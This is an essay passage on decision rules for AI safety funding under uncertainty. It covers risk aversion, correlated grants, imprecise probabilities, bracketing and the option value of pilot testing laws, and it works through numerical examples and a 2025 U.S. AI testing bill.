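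Even mild difference-making aversion rules out every existential-risk project in the study. Someone choosing between saving 10 people for certain and gambling on saving 1,000 maximizes expected value by gambling if the chance of success is above 1%. A person who requires at least 3% would reject all of these projects. That attitude corresponds to an exponent of about 1.3 if r is a power of x. With that exponent, the testing campaign would just pass if it were certain to have an effect, since it would need only a 59% chance of benefit. With a 30% chance of an effect, it would score about −5, because most of the possible outcomes would be failures.

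Duffy's road safety example shows that this penalty also applies to projects that may fail without doing harm. A campaign for drink-driving or helmet laws, with about a 24% chance of success, had roughly the same expected value per dollar as malaria nets. Low to moderate difference-making aversion cut the campaign's relative value by at least half because it so often achieved nothing. A funder who worries only about sign errors has no reason to penalise such failures.

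Duffy said that many of the inputs were guesses and that the study could not settle how the causes compare. It considered small amounts of spending at a single moment, with no diminishing returns and no spreading of money across projects. It also used a simplified model of the value of reducing existential risk. It counted only direct effects, which is a serious gap for AI safety because displacement and polarisation cause harm indirectly. The table shows how each rule treats a project with a given profile, but not which profile a real AI safety project has.

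### Caring about the world or about one's own difference

The column for aversion to the worst states is puzzling because, with no ambiguity aversion, a funder who especially wants to avoid terrible outcomes still scores the long-term risky project at 4, while a funder who is anxious about making a difference scores it at −5.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and the testing campaign has a 60% chance of lowering it to 9% and a 40% chance of raising it to 11%. The campaign therefore lowers the overall chance to 9.8%. If catastrophe is the only outcome that matters, anyone who wants to avoid it should prefer 9.8% to 10%, however averse to risk they are. The campaign no longer needs a 71% chance of benefit, because that requirement came from treating the outcome without the campaign as certain, when it already includes a 10% chance of catastrophe.

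Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues argue in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022) that being risk-averse about the difference one makes conflicts with benevolence, which they define as preferring whatever is better for the world. One of their examples uses a fair coin. If the agent does nothing, the world is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Option A raises this to 20 on heads and 10 on tails. Option B leaves it at 10 on heads and raises it to slightly more than 20 on tails.

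B is clearly better for the world. Both options give a 50% chance of 10, and the other 50% yields 20 under A and more than 20 under B. B stochastically dominates A, meaning that B gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. But A makes a certain difference of 10, while B makes a difference of either 0 or slightly more than 20. An agent who is averse to risk in that difference will choose A if the extra amount is small enough. With r(x) = x², the agent will choose A even if B brings the world to 30 on tails, because B's difference then scores only 7.5, against 10 for A.

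The outcome can be worse when several people choose this way. In another example, Rio and Renzo can each pick a safe project, which saves two lives but does a small harm, or a risky one, which saves either nobody or four people. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed, so if both agents choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives between them. If both are sufficiently averse to risk in the difference they each make, they choose the safe project, save the same number of lives and do two small harms as well. Two AI safety funders would be in a similar position if exactly one of their rival approaches to testing could work, but each chose something weaker and more dependable instead.

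Greaves and colleagues suggest that people who choose this way may be motivated by a desire for a meaningful life. They doubt that this desire justifies the choice, since acting on real benevolence seems more meaningful than a "semi-egoistic halfway house". But morality may include more than benevolence, so they don't conclude that such preferences are always wrong. They also don't object to maximising the expected difference one makes, which leads to the same choices as maximising the expected value of the world.

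A cautious funder could reasonably reply that funders can usually estimate what a campaign will change far better than how good the world will be overall, so they may use caution about the change as a rule of thumb for improving the world. The coin example also depends on B paying off exactly when the world would otherwise be worse. If a campaign's success is independent of how the rest of the world turns out, and there is a limit to how bad the world could be without the campaign, funding it never stochastically dominates turning it down, because the campaign could make the worst of those worlds even worse.

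That defence is weaker if the value of the rest of the world has no such limit. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has explored how great uncertainty about the rest of the world can make an option with a higher expected value stochastically dominant. For example, if that uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution, and its standard deviation is at least about 350 points, the testing campaign dominates doing nothing. A funder who is benevolent in the sense that Greaves and colleagues use must then back the campaign, whatever the funder's attitude to risk. A standard deviation of 350 points seems small for a whole world when one campaign can change its value by 100 points. The result depends on the shape of the tails, since the campaign never quite dominates under a normal distribution. It also depends on the campaign's outcome being independent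 of everything else, which is doubtful because fast AI progress could affect both.

A better defence of requiring 71% is that it crudely corrects for the overestimation that comes from picking the projects that look best, though a funder who has already shrunk the estimates doesn't need this correction. A funder may also legitimately set a stricter standard because they believe that causing harm is morally worse than failing to prevent it, as long as they don't also build that belief into the estimates of p and k.

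### Many projects together

A funder who backs many projects can be surer of the total than of any single project. Under Buchak's rule with squaring, one testing campaign scores −28. Seven independent campaigns of the same kind, judged together, score −3, and eight score +6. A hundred score about 1,450, fairly close to their expected value of 2,000, because good and bad results increasingly balance out and leave little risk to count against the total.

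Some philosophers conclude that risk aversion hardly matters in practice, since people make thousands of decisions in a lifetime and can judge each one as part of the whole series. Wilkinson replies that this conclusion has many exceptions, including decisions with particularly high stakes, decisions near the end of a person's life and some attitudes to risk. The philosophers' argument also assumes that people will stick to the plan that is best for the series, even when a single decision looks bad by itself. AI safety funders may well face the high-stakes exception, because a few large grants can matter more than all the others combined.

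Zhang used a similar argument to explain how someone could do good reliably when no single action is reliable. Each grant or research project is like a coin slightly biased towards heads, where heads adds 1 and tails subtracts 1. With 100 independent coins that each have a 55% chance of heads, the expected total is +10. The total is positive about 82% of the time, zero about 5% and negative about 13%.

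Zhang immediately added that real projects are not independent. People who fund a lot of work to bring newcomers into AI safety, for example, may have several separate accounts of how it helps. If they are wrong about a few important things, nearly all of it could end up speeding up AI capabilities more than safety. The number of independent bets that would give the same spread in the average result is

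n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of projects and ρ is the correlation between the results of any two. For 100 projects with a correlation of 0.2, this is 100/20.8, or about five.

| Correlation between projects | Equivalent independent bets | Chance of a positive total | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 82% | +10 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 66% | +10 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 59% | +10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 56% | +10 |

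Funding more projects of the same kind does little to raise the chance of a positive total. At a correlation of 0.2 between projects, even 10,000 of them are equivalent to only five independent ones, and the chance stays at about 59%.

Correlation between the projects doesn't change their expected total, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. A funder who cares only about expected value should therefore back all 100 projects in every row of the table. Under Buchak's rule with r(x) = x², the 100 projects score about +4 if they are independent and about −16 if the correlation is 0.2, so a funder who uses that rule would approve them only in the first case.

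The figures for correlated projects assume the totals are roughly normally distributed. The chance of a positive total can be lower if the projects are correlated because they share a single assumption. Suppose this assumption is equally likely to be true or false, and each project has a 77% chance of helping if it is true and a 33% chance if it is false. The average chance is still 55% and the correlation is still about 0.2. But the total is almost certain to be positive if the assumption is true and negative if it is false, so it is positive only about half the time.

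One very large project can have much the same effect. If 99 of the coins are worth 1 point each and the last is worth 50, the last coin almost always decides the sign of the total, and the chance of a positive total drops to 55%. Zhang worried that one unexpectedly bad grant could wipe out all the good a grantmaker had done. Zhang guessed that a person gets a fair number of bets in a career, that one or a few of them are reasonably likely to dominate, and that the correlation between bets is high but not very close to 1. Nobody has measured that correlation for AI safety grants.

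Zhang also suggested considering what a community achieves together, as voters do when no single vote is likely to matter. This would help Rio and Renzo, who would choose the risky projects if they both cared about risk in the total number of lives the two of them save. Greaves and colleagues accept this but ask why the group should be just those two and not everyone. Including everyone would mean caring about the world as a whole again.

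A funder therefore needs to consider how its grants' outcomes correlate with those of everyone else's work, as well as with each other. Ten more campaigns for testing laws in ten other countries would not diversify away the risk that the tests can't detect dangerous capabilities, because all the campaigns would then fail together. The course that teaches officials how to interpret safety tests would do most good where officials would otherwise mistake a pass for proof of safety, which is one of the main ways the campaign could backfire. A funder with a robustness requirement could accept a somewhat lower expected value to include the course. A funder who maximises expected value should include it only if the money would do more good there than elsewhere, counting any harm from the campaign that the course prevents.

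## When the probability of harm cannot be pinned down

A cap on p and Buchak's rule both need a figure for p, and the funder of the testing campaign may not be able to settle on one. Trusting the state trial brought p down to 0.30. A more sceptical funder might ignore the trial and count five of the 14 "helpful" past campaigns as harmful, because people still dispute them. That would make p 12/22, or 0.55. Any value from 0.30 to 0.55 is defensible.

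If the possible harm and benefit are equally large, the campaign has an expected value of +40 points when the probability of harm is 0.30 and −10 points when it is 0.55. It breaks even at 0.50, which is inside that range, so the funder needs a rule for choosing when the evidence doesn't show whether the expected value is positive or negative.

### Three rules for the same range

One option is to average the possible values of p. If the funder treats every value from 0.30 to 0.55 as equally likely, the average is 0.425, the campaign is worth +15, and the funder should back it.

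Under a worst-case rule, the funder judges each option by its lowest value anywhere in the range. The lowest value is −10 for the campaign and 0 for doing nothing, so the funder would turn the campaign down. This caution differs from risk aversion with known probabilities because the funder is guarding against a bad value of p as well as a bad outcome.

Maximality rules out an option only if some other available option is better at every value of p in the range. Funding the campaign is better than doing nothing if p is 0.30 but worse if p is 0.55, so maximality allows the funder to do either.

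| Range of p | Campaign's value | Averaging | Worst case | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.49 | +40 to +2 | +21, fund | +2, fund | Fund |
| 0.30 to 0.55 | +40 to −10 | +15, fund | −10, don't fund | Either |
| 0.30 to 0.75 | +40 to −50 | −5, don't fund | −50, don't fund | Either |

Under maximality, raising the top of the range from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the recommendation from "fund" to "either". Magnus Vinding objects to such jumps in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*. Because nobody knows exactly where the range ends, Vinding prefers rules whose results change gradually as the ends move, such as comparing midpoints. Here the midpoint value falls only from 21 to 19. But it still turns negative once the top of the range passes 0.70, and a funder who can't choose between 0.30 and 0.55 as the probability of harm may have just as much trouble choosing between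 0.65 and 0.75 as the top of the range.

The worst-case rule judges a project by its lowest defensible estimate, so it would reject a project whose value could be anywhere from −1 to +1,000. Under this rule, one pessimistic but defensible reading of the evidence can be enough to reject almost any project.

### A range with no weights inside it

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduces the subject with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, which suggests why someone might want a range of probabilities rather than a single one. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and a second holds them in an unknown mix. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on the first urn. No single probability explains this, because having no preference between the colours implies a 50% chance of red in the second urn too. A range can explain it. If the chance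 of red in the second urn is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, a $100 bet on either colour is worth $30 at worst, compared with $50 for the first urn.

An imprecise probability represents a belief by a set of probability functions. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) summarises a version by the philosopher James Joyce, in which a person's opinions are those common to all the functions in the set. A rational person must prefer one action to another if every function gives it a higher expected utility. If the functions disagree about which action has the higher expected utility, this rule does not determine which one to prefer.

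The range from 0.30 to 0.55 is an imprecise probability, which differs from the margin of error around a count of past cases. A margin of error comes from a distribution that gives the likelihood of each value, so the funder can take its average. An imprecise probability has no such weights. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, argue that in cases of deep uncertainty any exact probability would be arbitrary, and that a set of probabilities fits thin evidence better. They add that it borders on incoherent to call an exact p arbitrary and then demand exact weights for the possible values of p. Averaging the range to get +15 requires such weights, so it is open to the same objection.

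### Why a small bonus doesn't settle it

When p could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.55 and the funder may either fund the campaign or decline, the two options are incomparable, meaning that a small improvement to one doesn't settle which is better. Improving the campaign by one point puts its value between −9 and +41, so the choice is still unsettled. Funding is better across the whole range only if the improvement exceeds 10 points. Any improvement would settle the choice if the funder were indifferent, as when p is exactly 0.50 and the campaign is worth 0.

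A funder can't assume the unresolved part cancels out and let a minor advantage decide. That works when the options are tied, but here a one-point advantage doesn't resolve the disagreement between 0.30 and 0.55.

Adding a second project sometimes helps when a bonus doesn't. Suppose the course that teaches officials to interpret safety tests is most useful if the law would otherwise backfire. Net of its cost, the course is worth −10 points at p = 0.30 and +15 at p = 0.55. Maximality does not rank either the course alone or the campaign alone against funding neither. Together they are worth +30 at p = 0.30 and +5 at p = 0.55, so funding both is better than funding neither at every p in the range.

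Soares objects that people have to choose anyway: "When the gun is pressed against your temple, you cash out your credences." DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose doesn't give them a reason to choose one option over the other. This limited point seems right, since a funder could decide by flipping a coin, and nobody could infer a value of p from the result.

Incomparability also appears to leave people open to exploitation. A funder committed to the campaign could swap it for doing nothing, then swap that for the same campaign worth one point less. Maximality permits each swap, yet the funder ends up with a worse version of the campaign they started with. Kollin and colleagues answer that the funder should compare whole plans and reject any that ends with the worse campaign when the better one was available. This avoids the loss but requires the funder to keep track of what they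 have already given up.

### The unawareness argument

Evidence could still narrow the range for the testing campaign. DiGiovanni argues that for impartial altruists, who count effects on everyone, including in the far future, the range is too wide to determine which of any two actions is better. The argument has a normative, a conceptual and an empirical premise.

Under the normative premise, a funder is justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds only if they in some sense expect that an idealised version of themselves would give it the higher expected value. This idealised funder has the same evidence but can add up all the consequences. The real funder doesn't have to know the result or do the calculation, but needs some reason to expect that result. It isn't enough that the action seems good or follows a sensible rule.

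According to the conceptual premise, someone whose picture of the consequences is coarse enough has no grounds for expecting either of two actions to have the higher idealised figure, or for expecting the figures to be equal. On this view, the funder shouldn't assign exact expected values, and shouldn't always insist on a best guess about which action is better. "Misaligned AIs take over", for example, covers futures of very different value, so any single number for it is partly invented. Other outcomes have not occurred to anyone. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) quotes the economist Burkhard Schipper's observation that nobody can sensibly claim to give an event zero probability because they are unaware of it, since making the claim means thinking about the event.

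The empirical premise is that people's understanding of their total impact is that coarse. DiGiovanni points to how little anyone knows about the development of superintelligence or about civilisation after space colonisation. People also find new hypotheses in a biased way, for instance by noticing the ones that interest them, so the known considerations may not be representative of the unknown ones. The pessimistic induction from past reversals also supports the premise, though West disputes the examples.

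Some longtermists hope to avoid the problem by focusing on events that would fix the course of the future, such as human extinction, because the value of those events is easier to judge. Kollin and colleagues reply that people can know which outcome is better without knowing which actions lead to it. They cite two examples from the philosopher Simon Friederich: cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research on new pathogens, though meant to prevent pandemics, could help someone build a bioweapon.

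If all three premises hold, nobody has an impartial altruistic reason, on balance, to prefer any action to any other. DiGiovanni accepts that this currently applies to probably every pair of actions. People can still act on honesty, compassion and other values that don't depend on total consequences.

How much this applies to the testing campaign depends on what the 100 points represent. DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust their judgement where they understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases. People have a fair amount of experience with how regulators treat a pass mark, but none with how a testing law affects a civilisation of superintelligent machines. A funder who counts only effects in the next decade or two therefore has much better grounds for giving a usable range for the probability of harm than one who counts all future effects.

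### Do the unknown effects cancel?

If unknown effects cancel out in expectation, as MacAskill and Soares say, the funder can go back to the effects they can estimate. DiGiovanni objects that a discovery could upset that balance, as the testing campaign shows.

Suppose the campaign's known effects are worth +20, and the funder estimates its unknown effects at exactly 0. Then somebody discovers a new way for testing laws to backfire. There may be more harms of the same kind. But if critics have been searching hard for harms, the remaining surprises are more likely to be benefits. It would be a coincidence if these two considerations balanced exactly, so the unknown effects no longer average 0.

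Robi Rahman, a commenter, took this as good news because if discoveries show which way the estimates are biased, people can correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni answered that the discoveries point in several directions and it's unclear what the overall correction should be, but that this doesn't mean that no correction is needed.

The argument from discovery doesn't quite succeed on its own. A funder can have an estimate of 0 today and expect to revise it tomorrow, as long as the possible upward and downward revisions, weighted by probability, cancel out. Soares similarly argues that expecting unforeseeable events widens the spread of one's future estimates without moving the current one. The argument from discovery has more force against someone who has already made such discoveries, as AI safety funders have. They need some defence of an estimate of 0 beyond the claim that they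 have no information.

### Guesses that beat chance

In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) offered up to $50,000 for a decisive critique of the unawareness argument or an original solution to it. Many existing critiques amount to the claim that a rough number is better than none.

Gregory Lewis thinks people make better decisions when they settle on exact estimates and maximise expected value than when they use imprecise estimates. DiGiovanni responds that "better" needs a standard. If it means better results on average over past decisions, the claim supports using exact estimates now only if the present decision resembles those past ones. The two sides disagree about whether it does. The resemblance seems close enough for a law's effects over five years, and Lewis has the stronger case there, but there is no record of past decisions to compare with when estimating the law's effects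 over a billion years.

A commenter called Arepo asked why it matters that choosing a number feels arbitrary, since every belief ultimately rests on something unproven. Arepo added that estimates need only be as exact as the decision requires. DiGiovanni replied that the problem is the lack of any reason to pick one number over the others, not the feeling of arbitrariness. Arepo's second point does help the testing campaign, because the funder only needs to know whether p is below 0.50, not its exact value. However, the evidence doesn't show whether p is below 0.50.

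Lewis also argues that intuitions only have to be slightly better than chance to count as evidence. People forecast hard geopolitical questions with some success, and judging which actions help is a similar task. Suppose a funder intuitively favours the campaign, and such intuitions are right 52% of the time, whether the campaign helps or harms. The likelihood ratio is then 52/48, or 1.08, which moves the probability of harm from 0.30–0.55 to about 0.28–0.53. That range still includes 0.50. Only an intuition that is right more than 55% of the time would bring the whole range below one half. Like the one-point bonus, weak evidence may be too small to settle the question.

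DiGiovanni doubts even the 52%. Nobody has checked intuitions about total consequences against the truth, and they might reflect something else, such as which hypotheses come to mind. If the intuition's reliability could be anything from 45% to 65%, consulting it widens the range to about 0.19–0.60. The forecasting record suggests 45% is too pessimistic for near-term politics, but it is much less informative about the far future.

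### Ordinary decisions and rules of thumb

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, points out that people never have complete models, even for simple decisions. He asks why this should leave them clueless about doing good if it doesn't leave them clueless about everyday choices. DiGiovanni replies that the problem is one of degree, with a threshold. Two options become incomparable when their ranking depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. In the testing example, a funder has a justified preference if p is below 0.50 under every reasonable way of treating the disputed cases, but not if it is 0.45 under one and 0.55 under another.

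This threshold is clear in principle, but it leaves room for Ngo's objection. Someone has to decide which ways of filling in the details are reasonable. A person willing to dismiss far-fetched ones will find many more actions comparable, so the disagreement becomes one about how strictly to judge what is reasonable.

The philosophers David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen defend a different approach, in which people facing deep uncertainty use rules of thumb instead of comparing expected values. One such rule is robust satisficing, where the funder sets a standard for what is good enough and looks for the option that meets it across the widest range of plausible assumptions.

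If the standard is a gain of at least 10 points, the campaign meets it only when p is 0.45 or lower. A small grant to repeat the state trial elsewhere might be worth 12 points whatever p is, so it would always meet the standard. Under robust satisficing, the funder chooses the grant, even though the campaign's average of 15 points is higher. The rule is attractive when one option meets the standard at every p in the range. When none does, the funder has to compare how much of the range each option passes in, which requires weights that an imprecise probability doesn't provide.

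DiGiovanni replies that a rule of thumb can't by itself explain why the option it favours is better for the world. Someone has to argue that the rule tracks expected consequences, and the same unknowns affect that argument. The reply depends on the normative premise, which Thorstad and Mogensen need not accept. They can say that a good procedure is all anyone can ask of people with limited information.

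Thorstad and Mogensen also object to imprecise probabilities directly, partly because the rules for choosing with them can permit far too many options. Kollin and colleagues think this reasoning is backwards, because whether a model describes someone's beliefs correctly shouldn't depend on how convenient the resulting choices are. For a funder with a deadline, though, a rule that permits every option is a drawback even if imprecise probabilities describe the funder's beliefs perfectly.

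The philosopher Richard Chappell objects more bluntly that some actions are obviously better for the world than others, so an argument that denies this must have a false premise. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can simply see that an action's total consequences are better, because that verdict depends on adding up an enormous number of effects. Chappell's response is still reasonable for anyone who is surer of the obvious cases than of the three premises, but they still have to work out which premise is false. If the normative premise is false, the funder may be free to ignore effects they can't weigh. If the conceptual premise is false, they should form best guesses about even the strangest effects and include them.

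### Setting aside the effects nobody can weigh

Bracketing is an attempt to make the first of those options precise. Kollin and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between donating to the Against Malaria Foundation and donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. In their made-up numbers, the malaria donation is worth 10 units to the child it saves, and the Make-A-Wish donation is worth 1 unit to the child who gets a wish. Future generations lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if resources last. The chance that resources run out is 0.3 after the Make-A-Wish donation but anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 after the malaria donation, because saving lives might increase population growth.

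The Make-A-Wish donation is then worth 6 units in total, and the malaria donation is worth between −60 and +15. Maximality permits either donation. Bracketing sets aside future generations, for whom the comparison is unclear, and favors the malaria donation by 10 to 1 based on the effects on everyone else.

In the simplest version, bottom-up bracketing, the funder sets aside every individual for whom it is unclear which option is better. This can lead the funder to pick a clearly worse option. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit for certain and gives 10 to either Bob or Carol, with no indication which. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of the other two A would leave out. B produces 20 units in total in every case, and A produces 11. But it is unclear which option is better for Bob or for Carol, so bottom-up bracketing ignores them both and picks A because it is better for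 Ann.

Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which uses the largest groups of people for whom one option is clearly better or the two are clearly equal. Here that group is all three people, so B comes out better. If several such groups conflict, top-down bracketing may not rank the options. The pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026), in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, defends the simpler version as a way of putting individual people first. That seems to give up too much when the other option is certain to do almost twice as much good.

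Both versions can also rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin and colleagues avoid the resulting losses by comparing whole plans, as they did for the funder who kept swapping projects.

Suppose the testing campaign's effects over the next ten years are worth +8 points at every p in the range, and its later effects are worth anything from −18 to +32, for the same total of −10 to +40 as before. Bracketing sets the later effects aside, so it ranks the campaign above doing nothing. If the same money could do 30 points of good in global health over those ten years, and the later effects of both are too unclear to compare, bracketing favours global health. In general it favours near-term work, because people are usually less clueless about near-term effects. AI safety projects can still qualify, but their near-term effects have to justify them.

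Greaves and MacAskill doubt that reasonable imprecision is wide enough to have this effect. They don't think any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which reducing AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues call that confidence unjustified, since the work might backfire. If Greaves and MacAskill are right, the whole range lies above zero and the far future can stay in the calculation. So this part of the dispute is about whether p could reasonably be above the break-even point for such work.

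DiGiovanni, who co-wrote the bracketing paper, also worries that there may be no principled way to decide which effects to group together. If the funder divides the campaign's effects by decade, the first decade comes out at +8. If they divide them by mechanism, the only clear effect might be the cost to small developers, at −3, with every other mechanism too uncertain to call. Under bracketing, the funder would then reject the campaign. Until someone can say which division is correct, the result may depend on how the funder chose to group the effects.

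### Reporting a range and a break-even point

A funder who accepts exact probabilities can use the base rate of sign errors to lower an estimate. At p = 0.40, the campaign's estimated value drops from 100 points to 20. But if the funder is persuaded by DiGiovanni, frequent reversals are a reason to think that no single estimate, whether 100 or 20, was justified.

A funder who is unsure which view is right can still write up the grant by reporting that p lies between 0.30 and 0.55, that the campaign is worth between +40 and −10 points, and that it does net harm if p is above 0.50. If the alternative is a global health project worth 30 points, the campaign is the better choice only if p is below 0.35. Readers can see from the range that either option could be better, and they can take their own average if they want a single number.

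The report should also explain the basis for each end of the range. The 0.30 relies on the state trial, and the 0.55 relies on counting five disputed campaigns as harmful, so a reader who has looked into those campaigns knows which end to question. The report should state the harm ratio, k, as well. If k is 1.2, the same range of p gives values from +34 to −21, and the break-even point drops to about 0.45.

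## Reversible projects against large irreversible ones

A funder who can't decide whether p is 0.30 or 0.55 has options between a permanent testing law and no law. The campaign could ask for a small testing scheme with an expiry date, which legislators could drop if it turned out to do harm. There is a formal argument for this kind of caution in environmental economics, but it depends on conditions that AI policy often doesn't meet.

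### Why the chance to learn adds value

Economists first worked this out for wild land that can't be restored once it is built on. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) showed that the chance of learning more later is a reason to leave such land alone for now. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

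*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out a simple two-period version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building now brings the owner 5 points in the first period. In the second period, the building will be worth either 60 points more than wild land or 40 points less, with equal chances. The owner finds out which just before the second period begins.

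Building now is worth 5 + 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40, or 15 points. An owner who waits will build only if the news is good, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 60, or 30 points. The owner should therefore wait, even though building now has a positive expected value. Someone who forgot that the news was coming would value waiting at only 10 points, the average second-period value of the building, and would build now. Fisher admits to having made this mistake, along with "generations of benefit/cost analysts".

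The value of being able to use the news is the difference between the two ways of valuing the wait:

option value = E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve])

Here the option is worth 30 − 10, or 20 points. Its value can never be negative, because an owner who learns something is free to ignore it. The value doesn't depend on risk aversion, so a funder who cares only about expected value should also count it. But if no news arrives, the two terms are equal and the option is worth nothing.

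The 20 points are the value of learning for an owner who has already decided to wait. Waiting also gives up the 5 points from building early, so it beats building now by 15 points. Fisher treated the value of learning and the net advantage of waiting as equivalent, but *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes them. The owner should base the decision on the net advantage of waiting.

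The effect doesn't always hold. Arrow and Fisher's owner faces an all-or-nothing choice, and the analysis is more complicated when people can choose how much to build. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails for people who are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

### A permanent law against a pilot

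For the testing campaign, the alternative to a permanent law is a pilot that legislators review after some time. Its value depends on p and four other quantities:

- s is the size of the pilot's effects compared with those of the full law. Here it is 0.5.
- t is the share of the pilot's effects that arrive before the review. Here it is 0.2.
- d is the chance that the review detects a harmful pilot and legislators stop it. Here it is 0.7.
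- f is the chance that they stop a good pilot by mistake. Here it is 0.1.

As before, the permanent law gains 100 points if it helps and loses 100 if it backfires, so it is worth 100 − 200p.

A good pilot could bring 50 points in total. Ten of them arrive before the review. The other 40 arrive only if legislators let the pilot continue, which they do 90% of the time, so they are worth 36 on average. That makes 46 points. A bad pilot does 10 points of damage before the review and could do another 40 afterwards, but 70% of the time legislators stop it, so the average further damage is 12. That makes 22 points of harm. The pilot is therefore worth

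46(1 − p) − 22p = 46 − 68p

With other numbers, the formula is sG(1 − p)[t + (1 − t)(1 − f)] − sHp[t + (1 − t)(1 − d)].

The pilot scores 54 points lower than the law if the law would have helped and 78 points higher if it would have backfired. The two options have equal expected value when p is 54/132, or about 0.41. Above that, the pilot is better than the law, and it remains better than doing nothing until p reaches about 0.68.

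So the typical campaign, with its p of 0.4, is almost exactly at the crossover. The law is worth 20 points and the pilot 18.8, so on these numbers even a 40% chance of net harm is not quite enough to justify choosing the pilot. After the favourable state trial lowers p to 0.25, the law is worth 50 points and the pilot 29. If harm is 1.2 times as large as benefit, as in the earlier breakdown of backfires, the crossover falls to 0.37 and the pilot is better at p = 0.4, by 17 points to 12.

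The pilot is more attractive to the funder who can't choose between 0.30 and 0.55 for p. Over that range, the law's value falls from +40 to −10 points, and the pilot's from +25.6 to +8.6. The pilot is better than doing nothing throughout the range, and a funder following the worst-case rule would choose it over both the law and doing nothing.

The pilot's advantage depends on its errors showing in time for somebody to act on them. If d is only 0.2, a bad pilot does 42 points of harm on average, the pilot is worth 46 − 88p, and the crossover rises to about 0.48. If legislators never stop a pilot, good or bad, it is worth 50 − 100p, which is half the value of the full law, so it never beats the full law when the full law's value is positive.

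### Reversible doesn't have to mean small

When the law would have helped, the pilot does less good mainly because it is small, not because it is reversible. A full-scale law with the same review would be worth 92 − 136p, twice as much as the pilot, and more than the permanent law whenever p is above 12.5%. A pilot could also start at half size and grow to full size unless legislators stop it.

| Design | Value | p = 0.25 | p = 0.40 | p = 0.55 |
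|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent law | 100 − 200p | 50 | 20 | −10 |
| Pilot that stays small | 46 − 68p | 29 | 18.8 | 8.6 |
| Pilot that grows after review | 82 − 116p | 53 | 35.6 | 18.2 |
| Full-scale law with review | 92 − 136p | 58 | 37.6 | 17.2 |

Adding a review to a law of fixed size gains something if the law is bad and loses something if it is good. The gain is larger when

p × k × d > (1 − p) × f

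where k is the harm ratio. At p = 0.4 and k = 1, officials have to be more than 1.5 times as likely to stop a bad law as a good one. In the example they are seven times as likely, so the review is clearly worth having. If they can't tell good from bad at all, d equals f, and at any p below 0.5 the review does more damage than good.

On the table's figures, starting small is better than starting at full scale with a review only if p is above 0.5. In practice, a better reason to start small is that large programmes are harder to stop. Agencies hire staff, companies build their release schedules around the tests, and both may then defend the arrangement. If starting at full scale lowers d from 0.7 to 0.3, the law's value at p = 0.4 drops from 37.6 points to 24.8, below the 35.6 points for the pilot that grows.

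### Errors that nobody sees in time

The highest estimates of p, such as Karnofsky's, cover effects over billions of years, which a legislature can't observe in a five-year review. A funder therefore can't combine the long-horizon p of 0.49 with the short-horizon d of 0.7.

Doing so makes the pilot look far better than it is. At p = 0.49, the permanent law is worth 2 points and the pilot 12.7. If the review is no better at stopping bad pilots than good ones, so that d is also 0.1, the pilot is worth only 0.9 points and the law is again the better choice. The pilot's true value is probably somewhere in between, because some of a law's lasting harms also show up early. Suppose 30 of the 49 percentage points come from harms that a review would catch 70% of the time, and the other 19 from harms that it would stop only 10% of the time, by luck. The pilot is then worth about 8 points, which is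 still more than the law.

Some harms are easy to see but outlast the measure that caused them. If the pilot turns one political party against AI regulation, the change will be obvious, but ending the pilot won't reverse it. In such cases, d should be multiplied by the share of the remaining harm that stopping the pilot would prevent. If that share is one half, d falls from 0.7 to 0.35, and the pilot's value at p = 0.4 falls from 18.8 points to 13.2.

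Fast AI progress raises a separate difficulty. If the important decisions about powerful AI all come before the review, t is 1 and the pilot is again just half a law. An earlier review leaves more time to act on what it finds, but it has less to go on. For instance, at p = 0.4:

- A review after 10% of the effects that catches 30% of bad pilots gives a value of 12.7 points.
- A review after 40% of the effects that catches 90% gives 19 points.
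- A review after 80% of the effects that catches 95% gives 13.2 points.

With progress this fast, it might be better to tie reviews to events than to dates. A review could follow the release of a much more capable model, or the first serious incident at a company whose model had passed. This helps only if the harm becomes visible before the important decisions are made, and harm from false assurance may not.

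### What it would take to reverse a real testing law

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by U.S. senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is close to the running example. It would require developers of the largest AI systems, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Nobody could deploy such a system without taking part, and violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

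The programme would end in year seven if Congress did nothing, but ending it in year two would require another law. Even changing the definition of a covered system would require a joint resolution. If effects arrive evenly over ten years, a seven-year limit makes t 0.7. With the other numbers from the example, a full-scale law would then be worth 26.6 points at p = 0.4, compared with 37.6 with a review after two years and 20 with no review. The sunset clause still helps, but it applies too late to provide most of its potential value.

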